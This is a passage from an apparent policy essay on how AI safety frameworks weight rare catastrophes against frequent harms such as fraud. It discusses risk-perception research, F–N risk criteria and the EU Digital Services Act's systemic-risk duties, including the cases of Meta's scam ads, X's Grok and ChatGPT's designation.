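Psychic numbing is the weakening of concern as the number of victims grows. *Compassion Fade* (2014), a set of experiments on charity, found that sympathy and donations were greatest for a single child in need. In earlier experiments, people placed little value on saving additional lives when many lives were at risk. Numbing could help explain why a million small thefts attract less concern than one victim's story. But it should also weaken concern about an epidemic that kills millions, so it doesn't explain why a company would put the epidemic ahead of the thefts.

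The popular claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death has not held up well. A 1978 study suggested it, but when Pachur, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, reanalyzed that study along with two newer ones, the newer data did not show the pattern. People misjudged many risks, but whether they guessed too high or too low did not depend on how dramatic the cause of death was.

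### Whether this psychology explains the AI thresholds

The evidence that dread shaped the AI thresholds rests only on analogy. None of these studies examined the people who write safety frameworks, who are closer to Slovic's experts than to his members of the public. The September 11 case also differs from AI testing because travelers who gave up flying took on another risk by driving, whereas a company that tests for biological weapons doesn't increase fraud unless it diverts staff or money from preventing it.

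Some features of the frameworks do resemble a reaction to dread. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a model's abilities could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still mostly use capability thresholds that don't state a likelihood. People who feel strongly about an outcome may ignore how improbable it is, which is called probability neglect. However, Ayton and colleagues note that a large replication failed to support one of the main experiments on it. A simpler explanation for why the thresholds leave out likelihood is that nobody has good estimates of it.

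The closest evidence about institutions comes from American spending on homeland security after 2001. Ayton and colleagues cite an estimate that the government spent between $64 million and $600 million for each life saved, when regulators usually aim for $1 million to $10 million. They suggest that dread can distort government policy as well as personal choices. The estimate depends on how many attacks the spending prevented, which is hard to know. The comparison with AI companies is also imperfect, because elected governments have to answer to frightened voters in a way that those companies do not.

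### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Another claim is that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, and some also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

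The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it slightly. In the second experiment, though, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest.

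In every group in that last experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from testing messages on 1,063 people. Messages about job losses and harm to relationships or mental health raised their concern more than messages about extinction did. If companies had followed public fears, their thresholds would probably cover more everyday harms than they do.

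But these experiments measure what people think just after reading a few headlines, not how institutions divide their money and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects much of the case for distraction, but accepts that some distraction could occur if people talked only about future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Companies' budgets would be better evidence, because spending on catastrophic risk could grow while trust-and-safety teams shrank, even if readers of headlines worried about both.

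### Reasons for extra weight that are not bias

Dread can also be a reasonable response to a hazard. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, argues that an unlikely danger still deserves attention if the stakes are high enough. Expected harm already accounts for this, because it multiplies probability by severity. It is harder to say whether a catastrophe deserves more weight than its expected harm.

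Irreversibility is one reason a rare disaster might be worse than smaller harms with the same expected deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with a certainty that 200 die. Both mean 200 expected deaths. Sunstein argues that the first is worse, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. The survivors might be unable to restore the institutions they depended on.

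Losses can also be fat-tailed, which means very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event only five times rarer. Events that kill 1,000 then account for 10 expected deaths a year, those that kill 10,000 for 20, and those that kill 100,000 for 40. Total expected annual deaths keep growing as the analyst includes larger events. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't handle risks of this kind. Scams pose much less of this problem, because nobody can lose more money than they have or can borrow.

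These two arguments are partly about estimating severity correctly. If an analyst's estimate already includes the largest events and everything a society would lose, giving that harm extra weight would count it twice.

Lack of warning and the inability to learn by trial are more about how to respond. Curl's maintainers could end their bounty, change platforms and close for a month, and see what happened each time. A company can't test safeguards against an engineered epidemic this way, because even one failure may be unacceptable. It has to act before it has data, and a capability threshold lets it do so. Neither argument justifies leaving frequent harms without a limit. Those harms produce data every week, so a company could set a limit and correct it later.

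Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, offer another argument for fearing rare disasters. In their simulations, a disaster that killed many people at once reduced the population more over time than a continuous risk that killed the same number. Timing can produce such a result. If 1,000 people die at the start of a decade, they lose 10,000 years of life within that decade, but if 100 die at the start of each year, the loss is 5,500 years. The difference disappears if the disaster is equally likely to strike at the start of any of the ten years, because the average loss is then also 5,500 years.

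### How F–N lines set limits

Engineers have a way to write extra weight on catastrophes into a rule. An F–N line caps the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the formula:

Frequency of accidents that kill N or more ≤ C / N^α

C is the tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α determines how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −α. For example, a regulator might tolerate one accident with 10 or more deaths every 1,000 years.

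| Deaths, at least | Tolerated at slope −1 | Tolerated at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 100 years | Once in 10 years |
| 10 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |

A slope of −1 is neutral, because an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 100 times rarer. The Dutch nuclear rule described earlier has a slope of −2, and the Netherlands uses the same slope for industrial sites.

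An F–N line limits how often single accidents of a given size or larger may happen, so it could cover frequent harm if it extended to small enough losses. For AI, a regulator could draw the line in dollars and, for example, tolerate a loss of $1 billion or more once in 100 years.

| Loss per incident, at least | Tolerated at slope −1 | Tolerated at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2,000 a year | 400 million a year |
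| $1 million | 10 a year | 10,000 a year |
| $1 billion | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| $100 billion | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |

With a slope of −1, the hypothetical scammers who succeeded 2,000 times a year, at $5,000 each, would be exactly at the limit, and so would the 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If the scammers tripled their attempts, they would reach three times the limit. With a slope of −2, the catastrophe would be 100 times over its limit, but the limit for the scams would be 400 million successes a year, which no realistic amount of fraud would reach. A regulator that wanted to be strict about both could use the steeper slope only above $1 billion.

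TU Delft's example of a popular car shows why such a rule should include the number of incidents. Each car has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. At that same risk per car, 1,000 cars would cause one death in 100 years, while 10 million would cause 100 deaths a year.

Dutch flood experts proposed a different rule, which limits the expected number of deaths plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly toll varies. The rule counts frequent harm through the average and gives catastrophes extra weight through the variation. Applied to dollars instead of deaths, it would score the 2,000 scams at about $10.7 million and the catastrophe at about $3 billion, although both have an expected cost of $10 million. Enough fraud would still break the limit, though it would have to grow roughly 300-fold to score as high as the catastrophe.

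*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) explains a serious flaw in F–N lines. A system passes or fails according to the one accident size at which it comes closest to the line, or exceeds it most. A system that touches the line at one size therefore gets the same result as one that touches it at every size, even though the second does much more harm in total. Peak-capability tests have the same problem.

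The flaw can also make the results inconsistent. Suppose one system kills 10 people once in 10 years, another kills 100 people once in 100 years, and both are exactly at their limits. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the limit because there are two systems, together they appear to reach only 55% of the new limit. Evans and his co-author Verlander preferred to minimize expected disutility, which adds up the harm from accidents of every size and can still give large ones more weight.

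### Whether the public wants extra weight on catastrophes

Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, found no support for the claim that the public is especially averse to large accidents, which regulators often use to justify steep lines. In one of his experiments, people chose between road safety policies that differed in the number of accidents and deaths. Their choices implied that an accident with six deaths was about 4.5 times as bad as an accident with one, so the weight they gave to large accidents was slightly less than proportional to the number of deaths.

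Most other studies have found similar results. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results on choices about deaths. In 13 of them, people preferred a smaller chance of more deaths to a larger chance of fewer deaths when the expected number of deaths was similar. Three showed the opposite preference, and three were mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

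Fairness may explain some of these choices. In one experiment, 53 participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders, and all but one gave everyone the same weak dose instead of protecting half the islanders well. The expected number of deaths was the same either way, but equal doses made very high and very low death tolls more likely. The participants seem to have cared more about not abandoning anyone than about avoiding the worst outcome.

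The wording of a question can also reverse people's answers. When researchers described a disease program by how many people it would save, 72% chose the certain result, but when they described the same program by how many would die, 78% chose the gamble. One of the three studies that found aversion to catastrophes concerned nuclear accidents, as Slovic's work on dread would predict.

These choices were all hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge an epidemic that could kill millions. Irreversibility and fat tails could still justify a steep line for disasters of that size. But a company or regulator that ignores frequent harms can't easily claim to be following public opinion. When Rheinberger questioned participants afterward, they said officials should be held accountable for repeated small accidents, and tended to excuse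 the rare large ones as chance.

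## The EU Digital Services Act as a law on aggregate harm

The European Union already holds some companies accountable for repeated small harms. Its Digital Services Act covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The largest of these must look for risks across their whole service, however little damage each incident does. Scams and fake sexual images fall within the Act's scope. But the Act doesn't set a limit on total harm, and the companies' reports contain few of the numbers needed to calculate one.

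### How the duties work

The Digital Services Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), applies its risk duties to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These companies must assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34 covers four groups of risk: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and a group that includes health, children and gender-based violence.

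Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, with particular regard for free expression. Under Article 37, independent auditors check whether the company has complied. The company must then publish its assessments and the audits.

The Digital Services Act defines risks by subject and sets no minimum damage per incident, unlike California's SB 53, which uses single-incident thresholds. Recital 79, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, says companies "could" assess whether a harm might affect many people, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to repair. Recitals guide how a law is read but are not binding on their own.

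The Act also covers slow, repairable harms, which the Frontier Model Forum's criteria tend to exclude. Such harms may count for less, but the company still has to assess them.

A trigger based on reach assumes that large services do more harm. *What is the harm in size* (2021), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, identifies this assumption as the starting point of the Act, which was then still a proposal. The assumption is reasonable on average but can fail badly in particular cases, such as this hypothetical one.

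| | Large service | Small service |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in the EU | 50 million | 1 million |
| Users defrauded in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Victims in a year | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Must it assess systemic risks? | Yes | No |

The small service has twice as many victims but none of these duties, although it still has to deal with illegal content that people report. An app that only made fake nudes could likewise stay below 45 million users indefinitely.

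### How X rated child abuse images

X's assessments show how a company rates a frequent harm. X defines inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, as "a function of probability and severity", as quoted by ECNL (2026), a nonprofit that works on civic freedoms. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. Google (2025) follows a similar sequence, rating the inherent risk first and then its own preparedness.

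According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" in one of its reports, but concludes that its controls manage the risk and rates the spread of such material a "low risk item". To check that rating, a reader would need to know how many such images people posted, how many views they had before X removed them, and what share X missed. ECNL found that TikTok had rated its residual risk to fundamental rights "Medium" without substantively explaining how it reached that rating. ECNL criticizes X's report on similar grounds.

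Ratings of this kind can also hide how often a harm occurs. Suppose a company scores probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Scam advertisements appear every day, so their probability is 5. If a typical victim loses a few hundred euros, the company might rate severity at 2, for a total of 10 out of 25. If the number of scams then rises tenfold, both the probability and the total stay the same, and the company can report a stable risk. The increase can change the total only if the company rates severity for all the victims together. Recital 79 supports doing so, since it mentions the number of people affected.

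### What the reports leave out

Companies published the first assessments in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that most of these assessments, and the audits, were not specific about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. Companies published a second set in November 2025. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change in how the companies dealt with risks to public debate and elections.

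Some companies may not have the missing numbers either. YouTube's assessment lists several safety features but gives little detail on whether they work. Internal records described by the Knight-Georgetown Institute show that in 2025 YouTube's teams didn't know whether two of these features, its break and bedtime reminders, were effective. An auditor can confirm that a company has such a feature without learning whether it prevents any harm.

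Another difficulty is the lack of an agreed definition of failure. CERRE's *Elements for effective systemic risk assessment under the DSA* compares the Act with financial regulation, which has calculable benchmarks for a systemic crisis, and finds no European consensus on an equivalent for many of the Act's risks. Vague reporting is therefore understandable for public debate, which has no natural unit of measurement, but harder to justify for fraud, where companies could at least count advertisements, accounts and complaints.

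The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, publishes a yearly overview of the risks. The second edition, from July 2026, draws on reports from 23 platforms and two search engines, along with outside research. It lists financial scams, particularly in advertising, among the most prominent and recurrent risks, and describes methods such as AI-generated endorsements, fake countdown timers and the use of health authorities' logos.

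But the overview covers only risks, not harm that has already happened, so readers learn that scams are common but not how many people lost money. The Board also declines to judge whether any company has complied or to call any safeguard a "best practice". Some caution is reasonable because the European Commission may be investigating the same companies. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), an academic critique, had already found the first edition's treatment of both risks and remedies inadequate.

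### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

On December 3, 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements were displayed billions of times in the EU. The Commission thinks Meta did not properly assess how severe or probable the risk was. It also found that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments.

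The Commission's complaint is about volume, so the case could go ahead without any single advertisement causing a disaster. One of the Commission's examples is Meta's failure to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements, often automatically.

SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes how Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group whose reports platforms must handle with priority, got Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025. The group estimates that these pages had run 5.9 million advertisements for fraud, illegal gambling and the like, or about 225 per page, so removing a page achieves far more than removing an advertisement. Civil-society groups similarly complained to the Board that when platforms delete single advertisements but leave the accounts, the same people carry on.

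According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. It removed the other 8%, nearly 13 million, only after a report. The 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so it doesn't show how many scams Meta missed.

None of these figures measures losses. If one display in a million leads someone to lose €1,000, a billion displays cause €1 million in losses. If one in 10,000 does, the losses are €100 million. Meta can count displays and clicks, but the advertisements typically send people to another website to pay, and the victim's bank handles the payment. The Commission has suggested that Meta exchange warning signs with banks to stop scams, and this exchange could also reveal how often displays lead to losses.

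The findings are not final, and Meta can still reply. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The size of the fine would depend partly on how long the breach lasted and how often it recurred. But the case has been slow. The Commission opened it in April 2024, more than two and a half years before these findings, and scammers could have changed their methods many times in that period. Consumer groups have also complained about TikTok and Google, according to BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers*.

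### The proceedings over Grok

The Commission opened its investigation into Grok on X in January 2026, after the flood of sexualized images, and had not announced a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into the platform. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers.

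If that reading is right, X probably had to assess the risks of image editing before releasing it, separately from its yearly report. The Act requires such an assessment before a company introduces a function that could critically change its risks, and image editing for every user seems a clear example. X could have based the assessment on the test with consenting adults suggested earlier and on the number of users who would get the tool.

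An assessment also has to cover whether a company has put enough resources into preventing harm. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A reviewer can see a problem with that level of staffing without scoring the probability or severity of harm.

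The Grok case is separate from the €120 million fine the Commission imposed on X in late 2025, the first under the Act, which was for breaches such as the deceptive design of X's blue checkmarks, not for a poor risk assessment. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches in July 2026. X is still challenging the fine in court, and the US government backed the challenge in September, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). Such political pressure makes it harder to predict how firmly the Commission will act on Grok.

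Even a weak assessment can have legal consequences. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission began investigating Snapchat in March 2026 after reviewing the company's assessments from 2023 to 2025. The risk of an investigation gives companies a reason to take the assessments seriously, but may also make them reluctant to publish figures that the Commission could use against them. A legal duty to report particular numbers would prevent companies from choosing to withhold them.

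### ChatGPT's designation

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties apply by January 2027, so OpenAI has not yet had to publish an assessment of this kind.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's European users, and that many conversations don't use web search. A worker in a scam compound who asks for a friendlier translation, for example, is using the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating chat as a system related to search, which would bring it into the assessment, but the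 Commission has not settled the question.

The answer matters a great deal because OpenAI's own thresholds don't cover persuasion or ordinary fraud. If chat counts, the company would have to assess consumer fraud and effects on elections every year and show what it was doing about them. If only search counts, the assessment may focus on things like which sources ChatGPT cites, and would leave out most of the misuse described in earlier sections.

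### A model inside a platform

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of AI models, while the Digital Services Act places them on the services people use. The two laws overlap when a platform embeds a model. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model embedded in a designated platform comes under the platform's own risk management, and the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be met unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

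For Grok, the spread of sexualized images on X therefore falls mainly under the Digital Services Act, while the model's ability to help make a biological weapon falls under the AI Act. This arrangement avoids duplicate paperwork, but it works only if the platform assesses the model. If X leaves Grok out of its reports, there is no assessment to support the presumption.

Grok and X also belong to the same group of companies, which makes responsibility easier to assign than it will often be. If a social network licensed a model from another company, the network could see which images spread and switch the feature off, but only the developer could retrain the model to refuse. If a developer sold the same model to a thousand small websites, none of the websites would have to assess systemic risks. The main protection would then be the developer's duties under the AI Act, and the Code of Practice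 that developers use to meet those duties is much less explicit about fraud or fake images.

*Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* treats the two laws as examples of one distinctive approach and finds uncertainty about how to carry it out. The EU has chosen a simpler method for one harm. A ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect under the AI Act in the first week of December 2026. A ban doesn't depend on a service's size or on an estimate of total harm. Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. The Grok case gives some support to that doubt, but the existing risk duties would never have applied to a small app.

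### What would carry over to model developers

The Act's most useful feature for AI developers is that it defines risks by subject, without setting a minimum severity for each incident. A law on AI models could do the same for fraud and sexual images. The requirement to assess risks before adding a new function would also be easy to apply to AI models, because a developer knows when it is about to make a change that could greatly increase the volume of misuse, such as adding image editing or letting customers automate requests.

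The user threshold would work less well. On a social network, the users are the people who see the scams, so counting them gives some idea of how many victims there could be. A chatbot's users may be the scammers, and their victims may never have opened it. If 300 workers each used a chatbot to write to 1,000 people, the developer would count 300 users, while 300,000 people would receive the messages. A chatbot with few but very active users could therefore be used to do a lot of harm and still stay below the threshold. The developer of an open-weight model can't count its users.

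Platforms and developers also see different parts of the same scam.

| What someone would want to know | Platform | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the scammer asked the model to write | No | Yes, if the model runs on its service |
| How many people saw the result | Yes, on its own service | Usually not |
| Whether recipients complained | Often | Rarely |
| How much victims paid | Usually not | Usually not |

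A developer can sometimes see what a message is for because a scammer may tell the chatbot, whereas a platform sees only a friendly message or a polished advertisement. But the developer usually cannot trace the text once the customer copies it. X could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly on a network the same group owned. Most developers could report how many suspicious requests they received, but they would need help from platforms and banks to learn how many people were harmed.

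The Act's provisions for outside scrutiny are also harder to apply to chatbots. The Act lets approved researchers request data from large platforms, such as how many people viewed a post before its removal, and gives other researchers access to public data. Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private, and people tell chatbots things they would not post. Researchers could work with totals or with samples stripped of personal details, though removing every clue to a person's identity from a long conversation is difficult.

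A law for developers would also have to avoid the Act's main weakness, that each company largely decides what to measure. It could require every developer to report the same few figures each year, such as the number of accounts closed for fraud, how many messages those accounts had generated, and how long they had operated before the company noticed. Regulators would have to read the three figures together, since closures also rise when detection improves. The figures would still not show the number of victims, but companies would find it harder to conceal misuse with them than with a rating of "low" or "medium".
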